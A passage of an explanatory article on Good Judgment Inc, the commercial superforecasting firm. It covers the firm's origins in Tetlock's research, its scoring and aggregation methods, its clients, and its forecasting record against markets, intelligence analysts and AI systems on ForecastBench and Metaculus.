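# Good Judgment Inc: commercial superforecasting and its AI forecasts

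## What Good Judgment Inc is and what it sells

Good Judgment Inc sells probability forecasts. A client asks whether something will happen by a given date, and a panel of superforecasters answers with a percentage and the reasons for it. A superforecaster is someone whom the company, or the university research team it came from, picked for top accuracy on questions whose answers later became known. The word is the company's trademark, though newspapers use it loosely. According to the company's *Forecasting Services* page, the panel has nearly 200 people. The company also trains other organisations in its forecasting methods.

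### Origins

The company's origins go back to a study of how poorly experts predict. Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a series of small tournaments in which 284 officials, professors, journalists and other experts made about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts often did only slightly better than chance, and they usually lost to simple formulas that extended existing trends. Those with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues. These figures are Tetlock's own and appear in *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*, a 2016 grant write-up by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

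Tetlock rejects the common reading of the book, that expertise is worthless. The average was unimpressive, he told the New Statesman, but "there were marked individual differences among experts". Those differences mattered a good deal in his next project. In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, opened a forecasting competition known as the ACE tournament. It had five teams and about 500 questions over four years, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021). Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, his research partner and spouse, entered a team called the Good Judgment Project, which won.

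In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, Eva Chen, who worked for one of the losing teams, explains that her team focused on algorithms for combining a crowd's guesses, while the Good Judgment Project worked on the people first. It tracked each forecaster's accuracy, taught them about common biases, put them in teams, and only then combined their forecasts by machine learning. The superforecasters were a by-product. "I didn't expect it," Steven Rieber, who managed the tournament for IARPA, told the magazine. After the first year, the researchers moved the most accurate 2% of forecasters into teams of their own. They half expected this group to fall back towards the average, as lucky guessers would, but the group pulled further ahead. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner told the story in *Superforecasting* (2015), a bestseller that made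 the result and the word famous.

Tetlock and Mellers then started the company, according to Luckbox's *Science with a touch of art has replaced mysticism*. Accounts date the founding to 2014 or 2015. The earlier date may refer to setting up the firm and the later one to opening for business, since the research project ended only in mid-2015 and the commercial website began that July. Warren Hatch, the chief executive, was working on Wall Street when he read *Expert Political Judgment*, found an invitation to forecast on Tetlock's website, and became a superforecaster in the tournament's second year. Before joining the company, he had managed portfolios at Morgan Stanley and been a partner at Catalpa Capital/McAlinden Research, according to Luckbox's *A Superforecaster Looks Ahead*. Chen switched sides and became chief scientist. Much less is public about who owns the business. The services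 page calls Tetlock a co-founder but lists no shareholders or investors, so it is unclear what stake he, Mellers or Hatch holds.

### Keeping score

The company measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

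Some sources use a scale from 0 to 2, which adds the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no". For a yes-or-no question this doubles the score, so the same two forecasts score 0.08 and 1.28, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. A 0.2 on this scale is therefore a much better result than a 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. Scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so comparing two forecasters' averages means little unless both answered the same questions.

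One score reveals almost nothing about a forecaster, because an 80% forecast should fail one time in five. Many forecasts together reveal two qualities. The first is calibration, which means that events given, say, a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a forecaster who gives 50% for every coin toss is perfectly calibrated. In a 2020 interview on the podcast Manifold, Hatch called the second quality resolution, the readiness to move towards 0% or 100% when the evidence justifies it. Resolution improves a calibrated forecaster's expected score by lowering it. For an event given probability *p*, that score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.23 at 65% and about 0.13 at 85%. Hatch said that half of ordinary forecasters' answers fall between 35% and 65%, while half of superforecasters' answers fall below 15% or above 85%, and that superforecasters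 stay calibrated at those extremes.

### From a client's question to a probability

Clients usually ask questions that nobody could score as written. Chen's example is a pet shop that wants to know whether cats will become more popular than dogs. The company works with the client to break this into narrower questions, each with a deadline: whether dogs will lose popularity by February 2023, whether cats will gain it, and whether public approval of cats will rise in the polls. Only the last names a way to settle the answer, and the others would need more work before anyone could score them. The deadline can be arbitrary. A question on the company's public site asked whether a new coronavirus variant would pass 70% of US cases before 16 April 2023, a date that mattered only because the question had to end some time. Even common words can be ambiguous. In August 2025 Good Judgment devoted a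 newsletter post to a disagreement on the television channel CNBC about Tesla shares, which depended on what counts as a month.

This precision can make a forecast harder to apply to a decision. Rieber points to a US intelligence assessment that "friction" over Taiwan would grow. Policymakers care about friction, but nobody can score it, so a forecaster would have to predict something countable instead. The client would then have to work out what that forecast means for the decision.

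Once the wording is fixed, each superforecaster makes an individual estimate. The recommended first step is to ask how often similar events happen, which psychologists call the outside view. The BBC's *Andrew Sabisky* gives an example. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons about once every 30 months, which suggested a 10% chance of a test in the next three months. The forecaster then took the inside view, which considers current circumstances, and judged the chance to be 20% because the regime had been threatening a test. Hatch says the outside view comes first because people cling to the number they start with, so that number should be an informed one.

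The forecasters then read one another's evidence and arguments on a shared platform. They do not know who their teammates are, Hatch told the asset manager Aviva Investors, so that nobody defers to the most senior person in the group. Nor do they have to agree. The group's answer is the median, the middle value when all the estimates stand in order. Suppose five people say 5%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 72%. The mean is about 54%, because the one dissenter drags it down by more than ten points, but the median is 65%. On Hatch's account this protects the dissenter, since colleagues have no cause to resent an outlying view that barely shifts the group's number. If the dissenter proves right, they pay more attention next time. (The research team used more elaborate algorithms in the tournament, and the services page does not explain how far the commercial forecasts still do.)

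Hatch argues that teams give forecasters better incentives than betting markets do. A trader who learns something useful gains by keeping it quiet, and may even gain by spreading something false, whereas a member of a team competing against other teams gains by sharing. He grants that markets do well on questions within a week or a month of closing. One of the podcast's hosts objected that a lazy team member could copy the group's median and get a good score. Hatch replied that colleagues notice, that free riders get bored and leave, and that the company has not found this to be a significant problem. That is the company's own account, and the other host suggested a better check, which is to measure how much each person adds by departing from the median.

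Forecasters revise their numbers as news comes in until the question closes. The client sees the current aggregate forecast, its history, and written commentary on why it changed.

Hatch has acknowledged that the method adds little where good public probabilities already exist, as with oil prices, or where the decisive information is secret. He told Aviva Investors that the evidence supports forecasts up to one or two years ahead, that forecasts beyond that become less clear, and that at some point no method will improve them. The company has tried to forecast further ahead by splitting long-range subjects such as the energy transition into clusters of shorter-term questions, and by asking groups for their market assumptions over three and ten years and taking the median. When he described these methods, they were still experiments and lacked the scored record that supports the short-range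 forecasts.

### Recruiting the panel

Many of the original superforecasters came from the tournament. New ones come from Good Judgment Open, a free public site where anyone can make forecasts and build up a score. Open Philanthropy's write-up of a 2020 contract described "a handful of top performers" joining each year from the site's nearly 40,000 forecasters. Good Judgment staff reviewed the write-up before publication. The company says it keeps tracking members' accuracy after they join.

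Such selection makes sense only if accuracy lasts, and in the research it largely did. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos of Durham University Business School accepts that superforecasters are accurate, but objects that they are few and take years to find. He and his colleagues ran a smaller search, with 314 people over nine months, and found two. He told Popular Science that an ordinary organisation could hold its own contest and use its best forecasters without hiring anyone. Two people is not many to build on, but he argues that they need only beat the average. Good Judgment Inc sells a similar service, Staffcasting, which identifies and trains good forecasters among a client's employees.

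### What the company sells

FutureFirst is the subscription service. Subscribers get a dashboard of all the company's superforecaster probabilities, with daily updates and commentary, and can propose questions of their own. They can also buy single channels, such as one on the Middle East or one on US politics, and feed the numbers into their own software. The company also takes commissions for custom forecasts on questions that matter to only one organisation, and delivers them with a written report. The rest of what it sells is training, through private workshops for teams, public workshops for individuals, and a self-paced online course. The workshops cover how to counter your own biases and how to forecast in a group, and include practice sessions.

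The company publishes some figures on question volume but none on revenue. In its review of 2024, Good Judgment (2025) counted 1,132 questions live across its platforms. Clients and FutureFirst subscribers posed 151 of them, or about 13%. The total is a poor guide to the size of the paid business because it includes every question on Good Judgment Open, where members of the public do the forecasting.

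### Clients

Popular Science lists the interested sectors as finance, energy, supply chains, philanthropy, defence and intelligence, but named customers are harder to find. Good Judgment offers financial firms early probabilities on events that move markets, such as a Russia–Ukraine peace deal or another Chinese lockdown. It can make this pitch without naming a bank, and it tailors its custom work to each client's private concerns.

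A little more is known publicly about the company's government work. It works with the British consultancy ForgeFront and through the UK government's Futures Procurement Network, and its 2024 review reported that this business was growing. In November 2024, Hatch spoke at a Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs briefing on what superforecasting could do for Britain's Biological Security Strategy. On Manifold, he also named Finland and the United Arab Emirates among governments that had found the approach useful. When asked how far the US intelligence agencies had adopted it after paying for the original research, he said he wished he knew. He said some parts of the government were using the tools, but "they don't really tell us where and by how much".

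The one client whose payments are public is Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy lists three contracts, which together come to $456,500:

| Subject of the contract | Amount |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 forecasts | $75,500 |
| Forecasting review on power-seeking AI | $231,000 |
| H5N1 bird flu forecasts | $150,000 |

The COVID-19 contract dates from March 2020, and the funder revised the amount three times through January 2021. The bird flu contract followed in February 2023 and paid for public forecasts, according to Open Philanthropy's *Good Judgment Inc. — H5N1 Forecasts*. The AI contract, the largest, paid for the superforecasters' views on the danger that advanced AI systems might seek power over people. Open Philanthropy says it does not normally publish pages for contractor agreements, so there may be other contracts.

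These were purchases from the company. The $500,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in March 2016 was a grant to the University of Pennsylvania for Tetlock's own forecasting research, with no other conditions. He had in mind one project in which experts on both sides of a polarised issue would write and answer forecasting questions about it, and another that would turn pundits' vague predictions into numbers. The grant's one link to the company was Tetlock's proposal for the pundit project, which said that the company was also eager to collaborate on it with foundations and media outlets.

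### The Cummings and Sabisky episode

In Britain the word "superforecaster" reached the front pages through a scandal in which Good Judgment Inc had almost no part. Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, had reviewed *Superforecasting* for The Spectator, according to The Independent's *Daily catch-up*, and his January 2020 advertisement for unusual recruits to Downing Street cited Tetlock's tournaments as a tool for better policy. One of those he hired, a 27-year-old contractor named Andrew Sabisky, resigned on 17 February 2020 after newspapers reported his past remarks on eugenics, race and compulsory contraception, according to CNN's *Boris Johnson's adviser who voiced support for eugenics has resigned* (2020). The next morning, Cummings told reporters to read Tetlock "instead of political pundits who don't know what they're talking about". McInerney's 2016 profile,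 *Andrew Sabisky, political forecaster*, described Sabisky as forecasting on Good Judgment's open public platform and "edging his way" towards superforecaster status, with a best score of 0.22 on the 0-to-2 scale. CNN, the BBC and the New Statesman all treated "superforecaster" as his own description of himself, and none of them reported that he had joined the company's panel or that any job or contract connected Cummings with the firm. Tetlock told the New Statesman that it would be unfortunate if the public came to associate superforecasting with one political point of view, and that a Labour government might just as easily take up forecasting tournaments.

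## Controlled comparisons with other forecasters and with AI systems

### The ACE tournament

In the ACE tournament, five university-led teams each recruited volunteers to give probabilities on the same questions, which ranged from the price of Brent crude to clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Zimbabwe. IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, so the teams competed on only about 200 of the tournament's roughly 500 questions. The Good Judgment Project spent the tournament's last two years competing against control groups and intelligence analysts.

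*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project beat a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The control forecast was the simple average of answers from volunteers whom the project had randomly assigned to work alone without training. The winning forecast came from the project's best algorithm, so the 60% reflects the total effect of choosing people, training them, putting them in teams and combining their answers.

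Good Judgment Inc gives a different figure on its web page *The First Championship Season*, where it says that the superforecasters' median was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team. It also quotes Steven Rieber of IARPA, who said the project beat the control group by "more than 50%". Rieber worked for the sponsor, so his is the only one of these figures that does not come from the winners. All of the figures show the project ahead, and no rival team appears to have disputed the result.

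### Training, teaming and tracking

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the project also ran on its own volunteers. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive no training, practice in imagining scenarios, or a lesson in probability. The probability lesson took about 45 minutes and taught people to take the outside view, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, to join a team, or to trade in a prediction market. Everyone who made enough forecasts received the same payment, regardless of accuracy.

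In the second year the researchers kept the methods that had worked best and added tracking, which means grouping top performers together. They put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, the original superforecasters, in five teams of 12. The table shows average Brier scores for the second year on the 0-to-2 scale, grouped by how early or late in the period a question was open people made the forecast.

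| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Teamwork helped more than training. In the middle weeks, teamwork lowered untrained people's scores by 0.07, while training lowered the scores of people working alone by 0.03. Trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week and showed no visible difference from them in the last. Still, both effects were statistically significant over each full year, and random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that teamwork and training caused the improvements.

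The superforecasters' lead is larger but harder to interpret. The researchers chose these people for their accuracy and did not leave an equally accurate group in ordinary teams for comparison. The lead could therefore come from existing skill, better teammates, the flattering title, or effort. The superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question on average and answered 95 questions, while forecasters on ordinary teams made 1.6 and answered 61. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned experiments to measure how much the title itself mattered.

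*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, which luck does not explain well. According to AI Impacts, about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next. A companion paper, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people and found that accurate forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics.

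None of this helps much with a real surprise. In one 2011 question, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

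### Extremizing and the BIN model

Much of the project's advantage came from how it combined the forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues credited recruitment, training and collaborative work with about 10% each, and the aggregation algorithm with a further 35% over a plain average. The algorithm gave more weight to better forecasters and recent forecasts, and then "extremized" the result, pushing it away from 50%. A simple version of this step replaces the crowd's probability *p* with

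*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2, a crowd at 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. A crowd at 30% becomes about 16%, and a crowd at 50% stays where it is.

The rationale for extremizing is that each person holds only part of the evidence. If several people reach 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons would be more confident than any of them. If they all read the same newspaper article, they have no separate evidence to combine, and extremizing makes the forecast overconfident. When events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time, moving the forecast to 84% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale.

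It is unclear how well extremizing works outside the tournament. One expert told AI Impacts that newer data made its success in the tournament look like a fluke. This matters less for Good Judgment Inc than for ordinary crowds, because the algorithms only slightly improved superforecasters' accuracy. The company says that the plain median of the superforecasters' forecasts was almost as accurate as the project's best algorithm, which also used forecasts from 1,200 other people.

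Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers later used the tournament data to study why forecasts had improved. Their BIN model, published in 2021, divides a gain in accuracy into less bias, more information and less noise. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as overestimating the chance of change on every question. Information is the part of a forecaster's judgement that tracks what will happen. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when someone gives 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday without learning anything. The researchers found that noise reduction contributed consistently to the gains from training, teaming and tracking. This was unexpected for training, which the project had designed largely to correct biases. The finding also suggests that some of the benefit to individuals would disappear when many people's forecasts are averaged, since averaging itself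 removes independent noise.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat US intelligence analysts, who could read classified material, by about 30%. It goes back to a November 2013 column in The Washington Post by David Ignatius, who cited an unnamed participant in the project. The evidence usually cited for it is an unpublished study by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which covers 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Ignatius is very unlikely to have relied on that study, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when his column appeared.

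Goldstein's team found that the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm was 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market for intelligence analysts. The algorithm combined forecasts from superforecasters and a much larger number of ordinary forecasters, weighted everyone by past accuracy and other traits, and extremized the result by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler, both of Good Judgment Inc, have confirmed this. They wrote that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

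The two crowds also used different methods of aggregation. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, argue that this explains part of the gap, since small prediction markets tend to do worse than well-designed algorithms. The project ran a prediction market too, and comparing market with market gave its forecasters a lead of only 10%, which was not statistically significant, as the pair wrote in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). A plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts' market. So much the same volunteers won easily, roughly tied or lost, depending on how the researchers combined their answers. (Open Philanthropy funded the 2022 review, and Yagudin helps to run another forecasting group, Samotsvety.)

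That is strong evidence that aggregation mattered, but it does not show how much. Nobody has published the result of applying the project's algorithm to the analysts' own forecasts. Commenters on the review suggested other explanations: the volunteers were paid, analysts may trust secret information too much, and analysts may have been trading on questions outside their specialty, such as a Horn of Africa specialist trading on the price of the rouble.

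Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer an indirect defence. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, which was about as accurate as the algorithm that had beaten the analysts a year earlier. This makes it plausible that a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market too. But the argument combines results from two years with different questions, and finding no significant difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good.

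In the comments on the 2022 review, Hatch objected that most of the research it cited did not include superforecasters, so it could not support conclusions about them. He added that the best results come from using both superforecasters and experts rather than choosing between them. His first point is fair, but it applies equally to the company's own claim about analysts. His second has some support from a project on infectious diseases that Leech and Yagudin describe. Across 217 forecasting problems, experienced forecasters were about 3% better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best.

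The company says it has corrected some imprecise wording on its website. In March 2026 its page *The Superforecasters' Track Record* said that "Good Judgment", rather than the superforecasters, was over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts. The sentence still appeared under a heading about superforecasters beating all their competitors and did not mention that the analysts' forecasts came from a market.

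### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, tests AI systems on events that have not happened yet, so they cannot have seen the answers in training. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench* and found that superforecasters beat the best AI model on a shared set of questions. Tetlock co-wrote the paper, so he has ties to both the benchmark and Good Judgment Inc.

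Every two weeks the benchmark releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One of these asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel. On the main leaderboard, AI developers may use any tools, and the questions come with a recent market price.

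The human side of the comparison is much smaller, with 39 superforecasters answering one set of questions in July 2024. To compare them with systems that answered later questions, the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. For a market question, it uses the market's own Brier score as the measure of difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's score. If the market said 80% and the event happened, the market scored 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scored 0.01 and gets an adjusted score of −0.03, which is better than the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, using forecasters who answered some of the same questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, acknowledged a weakness in this method. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters,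 so the comparison between them was entirely indirect, through other models.

In October 2025 the superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The institute projected that AI would match them in November 2026, but in July 2026 it reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of them, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

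"Statistically indistinguishable" means the data could not rule out equal accuracy. Cassi's *p*-value was 0.41, so a gap like the one observed would be unsurprising if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It would also be unsurprising if one were slightly better, because the human sample is small. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, and those questions count for half of their overall score.

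### Good Judgment's objections

The company responded the same month with *Not So Fast*, which objected that the AI systems were being compared with a human result from 2024 and not with people forecasting at the same time. This is true, and the institute lists it as a caveat. How much it matters depends partly on whether superforecasters have improved since then, perhaps by using AI themselves, which nobody can learn from the old forecasts. It also depends on how well the difficulty adjustment works. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether the market had been unusually easy or hard to beat on the superforecasters' market questions. Correcting for this changed their score by only 0.0006, too little to affect the ranking, although the check did not cover dataset questions. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment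 argued in advance that the result of another single round would become outdated in the same way.

The company also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The tournament results support the idea that this held them back. In the second year, superforecasters' scores improved from 0.25 in a question's first week to 0.07 in its last, though forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. Ordinary teams also beat ordinary individuals. But AI systems on ForecastBench make only one forecast per market question, and they too could benefit from updating. The benchmark therefore seems reasonable for testing a single forecast but poor for testing the continuously updated service the company sells.

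Good Judgment's complaint about the questions also has some merit. The company pointed out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, look much like dataset questions. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders already considered the outcome nearly certain. Clients are unlikely to pay for help with many such questions.

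The easiest objection to test is that the AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it received, and Good Judgment asked whether the newer leaders were also copying. Dominus calculated that a system that repeated the price in its prompt would score 70.93 on the benchmark's 0-to-100 index for market questions, and that one that copied the price on the day of the forecast would score 72.26. Cassi scored about 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so copying alone cannot explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

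Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. That correction also bears on a worry that superforecasters had raised earlier, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that with enough AI entries, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Dominus tested Cassi and the superforecasters separately because other people had already singled them out. Both beat the market in those tests, though the evidence for each is modest.

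### Comparisons on Metaculus

In its July reply, Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, a public forecasting site where professional forecasters had beaten AI systems "by a large margin". In four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, Metaculus put a team of professionals against a team of the best bots. The professionals scored higher every time, and led by about 20 points in the last comparison. Both teams answered the same live questions, so their scores can be compared directly. But the comparisons predate the AI systems of 2026, and they do not show how Good Judgment's superforecasters would have done, because Metaculus used a different panel.

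More recent results look better for AI. Robert de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup in August 2026, while the contest was still running. He compared such results to exhibition matches because the Cup is not a strict head-to-head test. By November, the blogger Scott Alexander was citing the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) as evidence that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

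De Neufville is a superforecaster who now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring 2026 Cup. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind because the systems can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He now thinks human judgement matters less than he once did, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the opposite one.

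Superforecasters may keep an advantage on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. These are often closer to what a client needs to know. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and that they were working on a better test. Good Judgment says it has not found AI equal to its superforecasters in client work either, though it admits the sample is small. It already uses AI to generate questions and write reports, but keeps people involved in all its client forecasts.

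## How the company's forecasts have turned out

### Interest rates

The company's record is easiest to check on central bank decisions, because meeting dates are announced in advance, every meeting ends in a rise, a cut or no change, and market odds are available for comparison. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared the superforecasters with Polymarket, an online prediction market, over 25 recent meetings of the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. The superforecasters' average Brier score per meeting was 0.102, against 0.126 for Polymarket (lower is better). Karvetski is Good Judgment's senior data scientist, so these are the company's own figures.

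Karvetski also scored each day separately. Across 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters averaged 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159, and the superforecasters did better on 76% of days. These daily scores add little evidence beyond the 25 meetings, because each meeting supplies about 70 forecasts that are all settled by one decision. Even the meetings are not fully independent, since the same global shocks affect all four banks. The gap of 0.024 per meeting adds up to 0.6 over the whole set, so a few meetings could account for all of it.

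Many Fed decisions are also easy to predict just before the meeting. Before the January 2026 meeting, the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of no change at 99%, according to Fortune (2026). Forecasters can therefore gain an advantage only in the weeks before a meeting, or on the few meetings that stay in doubt.

Karvetski used every meeting for which both sides had forecasts, which rules out picking only favourable meetings. But the company chose the subject when it already knew that its forecasters had done well on interest rates.

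The Financial Times has made a more independent comparison, using futures markets. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts whose value depends on future interest rates, and analysts can convert the prices into probabilities. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, the newspaper's data journalist Joel Suss found the superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures in 2024–2025, and wrote that their lead was "looking less fluky as time goes on". In an October 2025 update, quoted in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, Suss found them ahead in 2023, 2024 and 2025 up to that point.

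Three years of wins is decent evidence, but it covers few forecasts because the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year. The wins over Polymarket and over futures are also not independent. Good Judgment wrote in *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025) that Polymarket "simply tracked CME pricing", meaning the odds from the main US futures exchange. In the same post, the company expected the superforecasters to finish 2025 about twice as accurate as either market if the Fed cut rates that week, which it did. That lead is much bigger than the 30% for 2024–2025, which suggests that a few meetings can change the result a lot. Some traders also buy futures as insurance against a change in rates, which makes the prices imperfect forecasts and may explain part of the superforecasters' lead. A client who would otherwise rely on market odds still benefits from a more accurate forecast.

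In 2026 the Financial Times added an AI forecasting system to the comparison. It tested the system on Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop it using information published after each forecast date. The AI only matched the market. According to Good Judgment, the system's explanation for its April 2026 forecast described a heavy reliance on market-based trackers, so one would expect a tie. The test covered only one system and little more than a dozen meetings.

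The company gives two examples of what its forecasters did differently. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, they held at 100% for a rate cut while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90% before coming into line. The Fed did cut rates, but on a yes-or-no question, moving from 92% to 100% improves the score by less than 0.01 if the event happens and brings the worst possible score if it doesn't. The second example is more impressive. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the Fed would stop raising rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Fed had given no sign of stopping, and they were right. The company concludes that an AI anchored to market prices cannot avoid this kind of overreaction. That may be true of the system the newspaper tested, but a developer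 could build one that relies less on prices.

### Elections and the pandemic

The company's most recent public test was the US Senate elections of November 2026. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment's data team scored the superforecasters' and Polymarket's forecasts for 16 races from the day before the vote. The superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better). Those figures assume that the Democrat Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. If she lost, both scores would be worse and the gap slightly wider.

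Iowa was the only race in which the superforecasters and Polymarket favoured different candidates. The superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Although 52% is close to even odds, his win accounts for about two-fifths of the superforecasters' overall lead. Had he lost, the lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

The races were also linked. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance of winning than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. A forecaster slightly more optimistic about Democrats everywhere would have gained in all five races from a single correct judgement about the national mood. Polymarket did better in Maine and Nebraska.

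In South Carolina the superforecasters gave the winner, Annie Andrews, only a 30% chance. Superforecasters, like the betting markets, also thought Brexit and Donald Trump's victory in 2016 less likely than not. Each such result is only weak evidence of poor judgement, though people often treat it as a failure, because events given a 25% chance should happen about one time in four. If one forecaster says 25%, another says 50%, and the event happens, the second gave it only twice the probability that the first did. It would be a much worse sign if a forecaster gave 25% to 20 unrelated events and none of them happened, because the chance of that is about 0.3% if the forecasts were right.

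By the same reasoning, a very confident forecast that turns out wrong counts much more heavily against the forecaster. On 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 COVID-19 cases worldwide a month later, as Scott Alexander recalled in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). The total did exceed 200,000, so the forecast scores 0.94, close to the worst possible. Compared with someone who had said 30%, the outcome counts ten to one against the superforecasters. This is only one question, and few people saw the pandemic coming, but a client would have wanted early warning that month.

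Open Philanthropy began paying for COVID-19 forecasts a few weeks later. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the first forecasts on the public dashboard came from the professional panel. People easily confuse this panel with the crowd on Good Judgment Open, but the crowd's results are not part of the record of the service that clients buy.

The dashboard showed each question's past forecasts. One reader saved the page almost every day in the last week of March 2020 to keep their own record, but found that the copies did not include the probabilities. Some useful questions were hard to word. When another reader asked about the chance of an effective treatment, Open Philanthropy replied that it had not yet found a satisfactory way to word a question about the timing, though Good Judgment had posted one elsewhere.

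### The foreign aid commission

One commissioned forecast is public in enough detail to check. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of the programmes run by USAID, the main US aid agency. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, needed to know how much health funding would disappear. Together with Open Philanthropy, it paid Good Judgment $144,000 for forecasts on six questions, according to GiveWell (2025). Twenty-five superforecasters took part in March 2025.

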